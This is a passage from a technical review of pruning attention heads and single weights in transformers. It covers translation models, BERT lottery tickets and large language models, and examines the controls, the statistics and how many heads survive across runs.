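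Zeros inside a head are also hard to interpret. In Movva and Zhao's model, the value and output matrices were about 25% sparser than the query and key matrices. Two methods that learn where to prune, tested by Gale and colleagues, kept more of the output matrices and removed more of the query and value matrices. The output matrix's sparsity differs between methods, so it can't simply reflect how much of the matrix the model needs.

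### The loop for whole heads

A mask over single weights leaves every head running, so it can't show how many heads a model needs. Behnke and Heafield adapted the lottery ticket procedure to remove whole heads:

1. Give the model random starting weights.
2. Train it briefly and save a checkpoint.
3. Train it a little further.
4. Score the heads and delete the few with the lowest scores.
5. Reset the remaining weights to the checkpoint, and go back to step 3 until enough heads are gone.
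6. Train the remaining model to the end.

The main saving is in step 3. Frankle and Carbin trained to the end before every pruning decision, while Behnke and Heafield stopped early. They used 8,000 updates and removed eight heads per round for Turkish to English, and used 15,000 updates and removed three heads per round for English to German. They chose these settings without a search.

The English-to-German checkpoint came after 25,000 updates, about 5% of a normal training run. The Turkish-to-English checkpoint came after 12,000, roughly a quarter of the way through the published training curves, which cover about 50,000 updates. Both are much later than the rewinding points Frankle and colleagues used for convolutional networks, and too late for the results to count as winning tickets in the strict sense.

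### Choosing heads by confidence

To decide which heads to delete, Behnke and Heafield measured how sharply each one attends. Let $a_h(t,s)$ be the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $s$ when token $t$ is the reader. The head's confidence is its largest share, averaged over all $N$ readers in a set of development sentences:

$$c_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max_{s}\,a_h(t,s).$$

In the toy example "Ann hurt herself", the largest share is 0.867 when "herself" is the reader and 0.665 for each of the other two words, so the head's confidence is the average of the three, 0.73. A head that always attends to a single token scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens scores 0.05.

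The idea came from Voita and colleagues, who had found that confident heads often had recognisable roles. But confidence depends only on the query and key matrices. If every entry of the toy head's $W_O$ were zero, its output would be zero, but its confidence score would still be 0.73. Confidence also gives a low score to a head that usefully averages over a whole sentence. Michel and colleagues' gradient score avoids both problems because it uses the head's output and its effect on the loss.

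### Turkish to English

The first model was a Transformer Big with 8 heads per layer instead of the usual 16. Behnke and Heafield halved the number to save time, after finding that an English-to-German model did just as well with 8. That left 144 heads, split equally among encoder self-attention, encoder-decoder attention and decoder self-attention. The BLEU scores in the table are averages over three test sets.

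| Heads removed | Encoder heads left | Encoder-decoder heads left | Decoder heads left | BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 48 | 22.6 | – |
| 50% | 34 | 19 | 19 | 22.9 | +0.3 |
| 61% | 30 | 14 | 12 | 22.8 | +0.2 |
| 67% | 27 | 12 | 9 | 22.7 | +0.1 |
| 72% | 23 | 10 | 7 | 22.5 | −0.1 |
| 78% | 20 | 7 | 5 | 22.0 | −0.6 |
| 83% | 16 | 4 | 4 | 21.9 | −0.7 |

Behnke and Heafield removed 104 of their translation model's 144 attention heads and lost only 0.1 BLEU. Removing 120 lowered the score by 0.7 BLEU, although it left just 4 of the 48 encoder-decoder heads. Michel and colleagues had pruned a fully trained model, and its translation quality collapsed once it lost more than 60% of its encoder-decoder heads. Behnke and Heafield pruned theirs with most of its training still to come, so it could adapt to the loss.

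The surviving heads were unevenly spread. At 72% sparsity, the six encoder layers kept 4, 1, 2, 5, 5 and 6 heads, counting from the first layer. The encoder-decoder attention layers kept 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. In decoder self-attention, the first layer kept 6 heads, the second kept 1, and the other four kept none. Behnke and Heafield concluded that the decoder needs self-attention only in its first layer.

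Turkish to English is a favourable case for pruning. Behnke and Heafield had only about 200,000 genuine sentence pairs, which they supplemented with 800,000 machine-translated ones, and a model of 157 million weights probably has capacity to spare on a dataset that small. Their result shows that a model can finish training with 40 heads and do about as well as with 144. But they didn't retrain the pruned Turkish models from new random weights, so the result doesn't show whether the starting weights of those 40 heads were special.

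### A smaller model, and new starting weights

Behnke and Heafield ran that control on a second model, an English-to-German "student" with 15.7 million weights, trained to imitate the translations of a much larger system. Its encoder had six layers of eight heads each. Its decoder was already very lean, with self-attention replaced by a recurrent unit that needs less computation, so they pruned only the encoder.

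For each pruned model, they also trained a model from new random weights with the same number of heads in every layer. The first two BLEU columns are averages over four test sets, on which the unpruned student scored 37.2. The last column gives the rewound model's lead on the 2019 test set alone.

| Encoder heads removed | Heads left, layers 1 to 6 | Rewound | New random weights | Gap | Gap on 2019 set |
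|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 5, 1, 3, 1, 5, 6 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 63% | 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, 6 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 69% | 3, 0, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 2, 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 81% | 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 88% | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Removing three quarters of the student's encoder heads lowered its score by 0.2 BLEU. The gap between the rewound and reinitialised models widened up to 75% sparsity, then shrank back to its initial size. Behnke and Heafield nevertheless described the gap as consistent and widening with sparsity, and took it as confirmation of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

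The 2019 test set should count for more because Behnke and Heafield used the other three, from 2016 to 2018, to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. On the 2019 set, the rewound and reinitialised models tied at three of the six sparsities.

Behnke and Heafield give one score per model and don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. Budhraja and colleagues removed heads at random from larger translation models and found a standard deviation of about 0.67% of the average score across three random choices of heads. At 37 BLEU that would be 0.25, so a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 between two single runs could easily be chance. This is only a rough guide, because the models differ and part of the spread comes from removing different heads.

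The average gap favours the rewound model all six times, which is some evidence for rewinding. But all six rewound models go back to the same checkpoint, and each has a subset of the previous one's heads. If that checkpoint happened to be a good one, all six would benefit.

Even if the gap is real, it might not come from lucky random weights. The rewound models start from a checkpoint that had already trained for 25,000 updates with all 48 encoder heads, while the reinitialised models start from new random weights, so the advantage could come from what the weights learned during those updates. Separating the two explanations would require resetting the same heads to their original random values, but Behnke and Heafield don't report such a run. The equivalent step made a large difference in Brix and colleagues' experiments with single weights. At 60% sparsity, the model reset to its original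 random values scored 1.5 BLEU lower than the one reset to the early checkpoint.

Behnke and Heafield returned to the question a year later in *Pruning Neural Machine Translation for Speed Using Group Lasso*. They used a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero during ordinary training, with no rewinding, and mostly pruned feed-forward layers. For English to German with six decoder layers, the pruned models beat the same architectures trained from new random weights by 0.2 to 0.7 BLEU. For Spanish to English, the scores differed by at most 0.1 BLEU, and neither approach was consistently better. They had 19 times as much Spanish data, but reached similar conclusions when they cut it to the size of the German set. They inferred that pruning sometimes works as a search for a good architecture.

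They also pruned heads in an Estonian-to-English model. One version kept 29 of its 48 encoder heads and scored only 0.1 BLEU above its reinitialised copy. A more heavily pruned version kept 6 heads and scored 29.8, while its copy scored 28.5. This is by far the largest gap in their experiments with heads, and it suggests the initial weights may matter more when very few heads are left. However, it is a single comparison, the more heavily pruned version also had a different set of feed-forward units, and the student in the 2020 study showed no similar gap when it was down to 6 heads.

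### Which heads, or only how many?

The reinitialised students show that a model with the pruned layout, meaning the number of heads in each layer, trains well. Behnke and Heafield never removed heads at random as a control, so their results don't show whether this layout trains better than others with the same total number of heads.

They did come across a useful comparison while preparing faster models for a translation contest. Removing three heads per round gave an encoder with 2, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4 heads in its six layers, while removing six per round gave 2 heads in every layer. Both encoders had 12 heads in total and started from a full student that scored 41.5 BLEU on the 2019 test set after training on more data. Here are their scores on that set, and those of a pair with 6 heads each.

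| Encoder heads left, layers 1 to 6 | BLEU on CPU | BLEU on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 40.8 | – |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40.2 | – |

With 12 heads, the even layout was slightly better on one kind of processor and slightly worse on the other. On a wider collection of test sets, both layouts scored 32.4 on either processor. Concentrating the heads in certain layers therefore made no measurable difference at this size. With 6 heads, the uneven layout scored 0.6 BLEU higher, so the distribution may start to matter when fewer heads remain. The scores of both 12-head models also differed by 0.3 or 0.4 between the two processors, which is as much as the advantage of rewinding in the previous table.

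Budhraja and colleagues' random removals support the same conclusion, even well beyond the 60% of heads they could remove with almost no loss in quality. When they removed 87% of the heads, keeping one per layer for each kind of attention, their English-to-German model lost 1.03 BLEU. They also varied which kind of attention lost the most heads. With 75% of heads removed on English to Russian, the three options scored within 0.1 BLEU of each other. With 82% removed, the model did best when decoder self-attention lost the most, which agrees with Behnke and Heafield's finding that the decoder can do without most of those heads.

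It is also possible to skip the pruning and build a model with fewer heads. Behnke and Heafield did this with Transformer Big on English to German, keeping each head the same size and starting from random weights:

| Heads per layer | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| 16 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 29.5 |

A model with an eighth of the usual number of heads lost 0.6 BLEU, without any search for the right heads or any inherited weights. A large translation model may therefore tolerate head pruning mostly because the task doesn't need many heads.

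Training with fewer heads hurt the small student more. On the 2019 test set, its score fell from 39.9 to 39.0 BLEU when Behnke and Heafield trained it with 4 heads per layer, and to 37.8 with 1. They compared these scores with 39.8 for a pruned student and concluded that careful pruning works much better than training a smaller model from the start. But the smaller models also had fewer encoder-decoder heads, while the pruned student kept all of them.

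The reinitialised student with 12 encoder heads is a fairer comparison for the 4-per-layer model because it also trained from new random weights and kept all its encoder-decoder heads. It scored 39.4 with fewer heads in total. About half of the 0.8-point advantage that Behnke and Heafield attribute to careful pruning therefore comes from where the heads are, and the rest is the disputed benefit of the starting weights.

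### Faster translation, longer training

Removing heads made translation faster. With 72% of its heads gone, the Turkish-to-English model translated a test set in 31.6 seconds instead of 46.8, about 1.5 times as fast, and lost 0.3 BLEU on that set. Its total number of weights fell by only 5%. The student model translated only about 10% faster after pruning, because its slowest part, the decoder, was already small.

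Deleting a head leaves smaller matrices that ordinary software can multiply. Removing single weights leaves scattered zeros, and a computer still multiplies by them unless it has special routines for sparse matrices. According to Behnke and Heafield, Brix and colleagues got no speed-up from removing single weights.

Pruning heads this way lengthens training. The student normally needed 475,000 updates. Pruning 81% of its encoder heads raised the total to 620,000: 25,000 to reach the checkpoint, thirteen pruning rounds of 15,000 each, and 400,000 to finish. That is 31% more, or roughly an extra day for a model that normally trains in two or three days. A company that translates millions of sentences a day might gladly accept this one-time delay. Behnke (2022), in *Structural pruning for speed in neural machine translation*, judged the method successful but named the training it requires as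 a drawback, and from then on worked only on methods that prune during a single training run.

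## Removing single weights from pre-trained BERT

In the translation experiments, single-weight pruning worked best when researchers reset the surviving weights to a checkpoint from partway through training. A pre-trained model such as BERT has already had far more training than that when it starts a new task. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) used BERT's pre-trained weights as the starting point in their search for winning tickets.

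### Pre-trained weights in place of random ones

Chen and colleagues used the same size of BERT as Michel and colleagues, with 110 million weights. It had been pre-trained for a million steps on masked-word prediction (filling in missing words). For each new task, they added a small output layer with random initial weights and fine-tuned the whole model.

The pruning loop is Frankle and Carbin's, except that $\theta_0$ stands for the pre-trained weights and each round removes 10% of the remaining weights. A subnetwork is a winning ticket if it scores at least as high as full BERT after fine-tuning from $\theta_0$ for the same number of steps.

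Fine-tuning scores vary from run to run, so Chen and colleagues allowed some tolerance in this rule. They averaged five runs and accepted a subnetwork if its average differed from full BERT's by no more than the subnetwork's standard deviation. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, full BERT scored 54.5 and a subnetwork with half the weights scored 53.8. The subnetwork's standard deviation was 0.9, so it passed. The rule is easier to pass when results are noisy. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a subnetwork could have trailed by 2.4 points and still counted as a ticket.

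### Tickets and controls

Chen and colleagues found tickets for masked-word prediction and for all ten other tasks they tried. The table gives the highest sparsity that passed for seven of these eleven tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question about a passage. SST-2 is the film-review task, and in QQP the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for SQuAD (a measure of overlap with the right answer) and CoLA (a correlation multiplied by 100).

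| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new random weights | Ticket's mask, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| Masked words | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 | 42.3 |
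| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| WNLI | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 |

On MultiNLI (MNLI in the table), BERT did as well with 30% of its weights as with all of them. With a random mask of the same size, it scored 15 points lower, even though the surviving weights kept their pre-trained values. The random mask is the more informative control here because it shows that which weights survive clearly matters at 70% sparsity. However, some of the gap may come from how many weights each layer kept. Chen and colleagues didn't report shuffling the ticket's mask within layers, which would test this.

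The ticket's mask did even worse with new random weights, losing 21 points, but much of that loss probably comes from the missing pre-training. In a milder version of this control, shown in the last column, Chen and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer, which kept their values but changed their positions. The shuffled weights usually did better than new random ones, but they scored far below the ticket on every task BERT had learned.

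WNLI is the exception, and its 90% figure is uninformative. The task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, and the dataset has only about 640 training examples. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, full BERT gets 54.9%, less than the 56% from always guessing the more common answer. A ticket therefore only has to match a model that has learned nothing useful, and even random masks come close. The same paper points out that WNLI's training and validation sets contain similar sentences with opposite labels, and reports that pruning whole heads and feed-forward layers on this task removed the entire model.

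QQP's 90% sparsity depends on the tolerance. When Chen and colleagues required a ticket's average to equal or exceed full BERT's, the highest sparsity fell from 90% to 70% for QQP, from 70% to 50% for masked-word prediction, and from 40% to 20% for SQuAD. Of the eleven tasks, only MultiNLI and WNLI kept their original figures. At 20% sparsity on SQuAD, the ticket scored 88.2 and a random mask 85.7, so choosing the weights carefully made much less difference.

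### Why rewinding no longer helped

Chen and colleagues also tried resetting the surviving weights to their values from 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the way through fine-tuning. No task improved noticeably. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 82.5% to about 83%, while accuracy on RTE fell from 66% to about 62%. They suggest that the model overfitted RTE's 2,500 examples, but full BERT's scores on RTE had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

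The likely reason is that pre-training had already served the purpose of rewinding. BERT's starting weights had been trained for a million steps, and rewinding to the 5% point on MultiNLI adds only about 1,800 more. This fits Frankle and colleagues' stability explanation, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure how stable BERT's fine-tuning was.

### Do tickets transfer between tasks?

A ticket that works for one task might contain the weights BERT needs for language in general, or only those that help with that task. To find out which, Chen and colleagues made a 70% mask for each task, applied it to the pre-trained weights, and fine-tuned the masked network on each of the other tasks. They counted a transfer as successful if the network with the transferred mask scored at least as well as one with the target task's own 70% mask.

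Most transfers failed. Apart from the mask for masked-word prediction, only the masks from MultiNLI and SQuAD transferred to more than two other tasks (four and three respectively). The WNLI mask didn't transfer to any. But many of the failures were small. If a shortfall of up to 2.5 points still counts as success, seven of the eleven masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks.

The masks for different fine-tuning tasks also had more than 90% of their removed weights in common. Fine-tuning probably changes most weights so little that those that were small after pre-training are still small at pruning. Consistent with this, a mask made by removing the smallest pre-trained weights, with no further training, transferred to four tasks.

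The mask for masked-word prediction differed more from the rest, and it transferred to every task, so Chen and colleagues called it universal. However, they judged its success against each task's own 70% mask, which performs poorly on some tasks.

| Task | Full BERT | Task's own 70% mask | Masked-word 70% mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| CoLA | 54.5 | 39.4 | 46.7 |

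On CoLA, the universal mask beats the task's own mask by 7 points but is 8 points below full BERT. For each task, Chen and colleagues also compared the universal mask with full BERT at the highest sparsity where that task had its own winning ticket. Under their tolerance, the universal mask was a winning ticket for five of the ten tasks. It was within half a point of full BERT on two more, and 1.7 to 2.9 points below it on QQP, CoLA and MRPC, a paraphrase task.

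Masked-word prediction has far more training data than the other tasks, but that explains only part of its advantage. When Chen and colleagues limited it to as many examples as CoLA has, its mask still scored 44.2 on CoLA. With as many examples as SQuAD, it scored 86.1 on SQuAD, slightly below SQuAD's own mask. More likely, pruning on masked-word prediction preserves more of what the pre-trained weights encode because that task produced them.

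### How far this holds in large language models

Few researchers now run the full lottery ticket loop on large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) quotes a remark by Frankle that he no longer recommends lottery tickets as a research area. Recent evidence comes mainly from work on compression, where researchers remove weights from a finished model and train the rest further on general text. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment with masked-word prediction, they start from the pre-trained weights.

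Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open language model with 8 billion weights, on 200 billion tokens. They then removed half the weights in its layers and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained the same sparse structure from new random weights, once on 50 billion tokens and once on the full 250 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over eight benchmarks.

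| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 200 | 9.0 | 68.6% |
| Half the weights, pre-trained values | 200 + 50 | 8.37 | 68.1% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 50 | 10.66 | 61.6% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 250 | 8.57 | 67.2% |

The pruned model performs about as well as its parent, but it had 25% more training. A strict retraining test would compare it with a full model trained on 250 billion tokens, and that model should perform better than the parent.

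The last row is a fairer reinitialisation control than the one for BERT, because the new random weights are trained on the same text. With 50 billion tokens they trail the pruned model by 6.5 points of accuracy, and with 250 billion by 0.9. Most of the benefit of inherited weights therefore comes from the training they have already had. Xu and colleagues ran each model once and found that the remaining advantage varied between benchmarks, so it may not be reliable. They also didn't train any models with random masks, so it's unclear whether the choice of weights mattered at 50% sparsity.

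Their parent model is probably easy to prune because it had much less training than Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 5.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. *CAST* (2025) estimates that the more tokens per weight a model has learned from, the more retraining it needs to recover from pruning. The amount of retraining also depends on the method. *SparseForge* (2026) reports matching CAST's results on LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model, with about a tenth of the retraining tokens.

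Perplexity can also recover before other abilities do. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) examines Llama models that keep two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can run faster. Retraining one model on 13 billion tokens reversed most of the rise in its perplexity and restored all of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another model, retrained on 1 billion tokens, reached the same perplexity but solved only half as many of the problems.

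Losses grow quickly above 50% sparsity. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B in stages and adjusted about 1% of its weights between stages. This beat the leading earlier method, but perplexity still rose from 5.47 for the full model to 6.66 at 50% sparsity, 10.99 at 70% and 20.98 at 90%. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 60.2% to 49.2% at 70% sparsity and to 38.8% at 90%, which is not far above the roughly 33% that models score when pruning has ruined them completely.

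They also removed 90% of the weights from LLaMA-2-70B, leaving about 6.8 billion. Its perplexity was 11.69, more than twice that of the full LLaMA-2-7B, which has about the same number of weights. For a model of that size, using one trained with 7 billion weights therefore works much better than removing 90% of the weights from a larger one.

These models might improve with more retraining, since Randrianantenaina and colleagues used only 67 million tokens, less than a seven-hundredth of what Xu and colleagues used. But for now, there is evidence that large language models can recover roughly their original performance only up to about 50% sparsity. BERT's tickets for masked-word prediction reached the same limit under the stricter rule. Its sparser tickets were for narrower tasks or qualified only because of the tolerance.

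### Sparse weights, complete heads

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a passage answers a question, and removed the smallest weights for as long as the model kept 90% of its original score. Each of the 144 heads still had between 40% and 59% of its weights, and each head's share varied by only 1 or 2 percentage points across five runs. The success of single-weight pruning therefore doesn't mean that a model can do without half of its attention heads.

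Even a much sparser head can keep nearly all its routes. In BERT, the query-key product that determines where a head reads from is a table of 768 by 768 numbers. Each number is the sum of 64 terms, and each term multiplies one query weight by one key weight. Suppose a mask removes 70% of both kinds of weight at random. A term survives only if both of its weights do, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A number in the table becomes zero only if all 64 of its terms are gone, and the probability of that is

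$$(1-0.09)^{64}\approx 0.002 .$$

So about 99.8% of the table is still non-zero after 70% of the weights are removed, and about 47% at 90% sparsity. Real masks aren't random, but for the same reason, scattered zeros in the weights rarely produce zeros in what the head computes. The softmax also gives every token in view a positive share of attention, whatever the scores are. A ticket with 70% of its weights removed can therefore still use all 144 heads and every connection between tokens, whereas a 70% mask over heads would leave only 43 heads. Testing whether BERT can do without whole heads requires a separate experiment.

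Pruning can also spread the zeros unevenly. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ranked all of a model's weights together by size and effect on the loss. At 50% sparsity, the query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B's first layer kept only 0.7% of its weights. At 90% sparsity, a key matrix in one of the last layers kept 0.1%, while one early feed-forward matrix kept 42%.

If every weight in a key matrix is zero, the heads that use it still produce output, but they spread their attention evenly over all tokens. In the toy head, a zero $W_K$ would make every score zero, so "herself" would give each of the three tokens a third of its attention. The head would still write 2.67 into the vector for "herself", compared with 3.09 before.

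The location of the zeros is weak evidence about which parts of attention LLaMA-2-7B needs, so it doesn't show that the model can do without selective attention in those layers. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every matrix, the perplexity at 90% sparsity was 20.88, against 20.98 when the shares could differ. Two very different distributions of zeros therefore gave almost the same result.

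## Removing whole heads from pre-trained BERT

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested whether BERT needs all 144 of its attention heads by removing whole heads and feed-forward layers. They found that random masks did almost as well as carefully chosen ones, whereas the tickets Chen and colleagues found by removing individual weights had clearly beaten random masks of the same size.

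### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, with five random seeds per task. The seed sets the starting weights of each task's small output layer, while the pre-trained weights are the same in every run.

They ranked the heads by the gradient score that Michel and colleagues had used, and scored each feed-forward layer in a similar way. The feed-forward layers matter here because attention accounts for only about a third of BERT's weights, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021). Each pruning step removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one feed-forward layer. They kept pruning as long as the model retained at least 90% of full BERT's score, first removing both heads and feed-forward layers, then only heads, then only feed-forward layers.

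Prasanna and colleagues called what was left after pruning the "good" subnetwork and compared it with two others of the same size. The "random" subnetwork consists of parts chosen at random from all of BERT. The "bad" subnetwork consists of the parts that pruning removed, plus a random selection of the parts that survived if there aren't enough removed ones.

They scored each subnetwork immediately after pruning (the removal test) and again after resetting it to the pre-trained weights and fine-tuning it alone (the retraining test). The average scores below cover eight tasks, excluding WNLI, on which BERT learns nothing useful. Full BERT averages about 82.

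| | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after pruning | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| After retraining | 76 | 73 | 69 |

The good subnetworks score 15 points higher than the random ones before retraining, but only 3 points higher afterward. The choice of heads and layers therefore matters much less when BERT has yet to learn a task than when it has already learned it.

The results vary by task. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. Scores for STS-B and CoLA are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies in per cent. The last three columns show scores after retraining.

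| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | Feed-forward layers kept (of 12) | Full BERT | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 95 | 8.4 | 84 | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| CoLA | 92 | 10.8 | 56 | 50 | 42 | 41 |
| MRPC | 89 | 9.2 | 84 | 77 | 68 | 68 |
| QNLI | 85 | 8.8 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 77 |
| QQP | 78 | 8.6 | 91 | 89 | 88 | 82 |
| STS-B | 77 | 7.4 | 89 | 75 | 79 | 61 |
| RTE | 74 | 9.2 | 63 | 58 | 56 | 59 |
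| SST-2 | 67 | 7.8 | 93 | 87 | 89 | 86 |

On five of the eight tasks, the random subnetwork beats the good one or comes within 2 points of it. It trails by 5 to 9 points on QNLI, CoLA and MRPC, but failed runs may explain part of that. On CoLA, the random subnetworks' scores have a standard deviation of 23 points, about what four runs at 53 and one at zero would give. On MRPC, four runs at 77 and one that gave the rarer answer every time would produce roughly the reported average and spread. Fine-tuning BERT on small datasets is prone to such failures. Prasanna and colleagues also point out that the good masks have an advantage because each was selected to suit the seed it is tested with.

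Removing single weights gave very different results in the same study. When Prasanna and colleagues removed the smallest weights, the good subnetworks averaged 81 after retraining, the random ones 62 and the bad ones 51. These subnetworks were somewhat smaller, but that is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between good and random. A more likely reason is that a random mask over single weights damages every head, whereas a random mask over heads leaves the weights of each surviving head intact.

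### How bad is a bad subnetwork?

Across all nine tasks, the retrained bad subnetworks averaged 67. An older system without a transformer averaged 68. It combined a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions, with word vectors from ELMo, an earlier pre-trained language model. Despite the similar averages, the two systems' scores differed widely on some tasks. On MNLI, for example, the bad subnetwork scored 80 and the BiLSTM 68, while on STS-B the BiLSTM led by 70 to 60. Doubling the bad subnetworks' fine-tuning from three epochs to six didn't improve their average.

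Prasanna and colleagues also gave BERT new random weights, pruned it at random to the same size, and trained it on each task. This model averaged 52, while the bad subnetworks averaged 15 points more. This difference shows that even the parts with the lowest scores contain something useful from pre-training.

However, "bad" is a misleading name for subnetworks of this size. On MNLI, pruning removed 49 heads and kept 95, so a bad subnetwork with 95 heads must include about 46 that are also in the good one. On average, it must also share 4.8 of its 8.4 feed-forward layers with the good one. On CoLA, pruning removed only 1.2 feed-forward layers, so 9.6 of the bad subnetwork's 10.8 layers are also in the good one. Random subnetworks overlap even more with the good ones. On MNLI, a random choice of 95 heads would include about 63 of the good subnetwork's heads.

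With that much overlap, similar scores are not strong evidence that different parts of BERT can do the same job. Removing this many heads also has little effect on accuracy. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) removed heads but no feed-forward layers from multilingual BERT. Removing a random half of the heads lowered average accuracy on GLUE tasks by only 2% of its original value, similar to what Budhraja and colleagues had found for ordinary BERT.

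The good masks may not be the best available, either. The ranking in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), like Li and colleagues' learned choice of heads, beat the gradient score when few heads were left. With 10% of BERT's heads, accuracy on MNLI was about 60% using the attribution ranking and about 40% using the gradient score. A better ranking might therefore have widened the good subnetworks' lead over the random ones.

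### Different heads survive in different runs

If a task depends on particular heads, those heads should survive whichever seed the experimenter uses. Prasanna and colleagues checked this with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far several yes-or-no judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_c}{1-A_c}.$$

Here $A$ is how often two runs agree on whether to keep a head, averaged over all heads and pairs of runs, and $A_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means all the masks are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random masks would.

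For QNLI, for example, Prasanna and colleagues give the number of runs in which each head survived, and those counts imply that two runs agree on whether to keep a head 66.3% of the time. Each run keeps about 59% of the heads, so two random masks would both keep a given head with probability 0.35 and both remove it with probability 0.17, for a chance agreement of 51.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.663 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517), or 0.30. Across the tasks, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32.

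These values are low, and Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability to the importance scores. At any pruning step, most heads have low scores, and removing one does about as little harm as removing another, so small differences between output layers can determine which heads go first. The low values can't come from heads swapping places between runs, as hidden units do in networks trained from different random weights, because all five runs start from the same pre-trained BERT. Head 3 of layer 5, for example, is the same head each time.

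The masks from different runs still overlap more than chance would predict. On QNLI, 31 heads survived all five runs, while independent random choices would have left about 10. Another 17 never survived, compared with an expected 2. The other tasks show the same pattern, with between 11 heads (on RTE) and 40 (on MNLI) surviving every run, two to six times as many as expected by chance. BERT therefore seems to have a minority of heads that pruning reliably keeps, a smaller group that it reliably removes, and many others whose survival depends on the seed.

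The task has a fairly weak influence on which heads survive. Two QNLI runs with different seeds share 61 surviving heads on average, compared with about 50 expected by chance. A QNLI run and an MRPC run share 57, compared with about 53 by chance. Prasanna and colleagues also found that the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, share fewer heads than MRPC and MNLI do.

Accuracy varies more between seeds as more heads are removed. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) pruned BERT with the gradient score over five seeds. On QNLI, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.09 points with 10% of the heads removed, 0.7 with 30% and 3.5 with 50%.

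Head positions also vary when the whole model is retrained from new random weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared several training runs of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at similar times in each run but in different places. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) retrained GPT-like models and found that heads in the middle layers varied the most, particularly in deeper models. A head mask from one such model would mean little in another unless someone first matched their heads.

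Some methods do select the same heads repeatedly. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ranked heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and got almost the same ranking from each of three seeds. But the seeds changed only the tool that scored the heads, not CLIP itself. In another image model, InternVL, the overlap between two selections fell to 0.25 in the deepest layer, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect. The paper attributes this to the model having no localised circuit. The same could be true of the many BERT heads whose survival depends on the seed.

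### Do all tickets win?

Prasanna and colleagues called the heads and feed-forward layers that survived pruning in every run "super-survivors". These make a better test because they are few enough to compare with subnetworks that share none of their parts. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the super-survivors alone. They also built a bad subnetwork of the same size from the parts least likely to survive, and a random one from parts that neither of the other two used.

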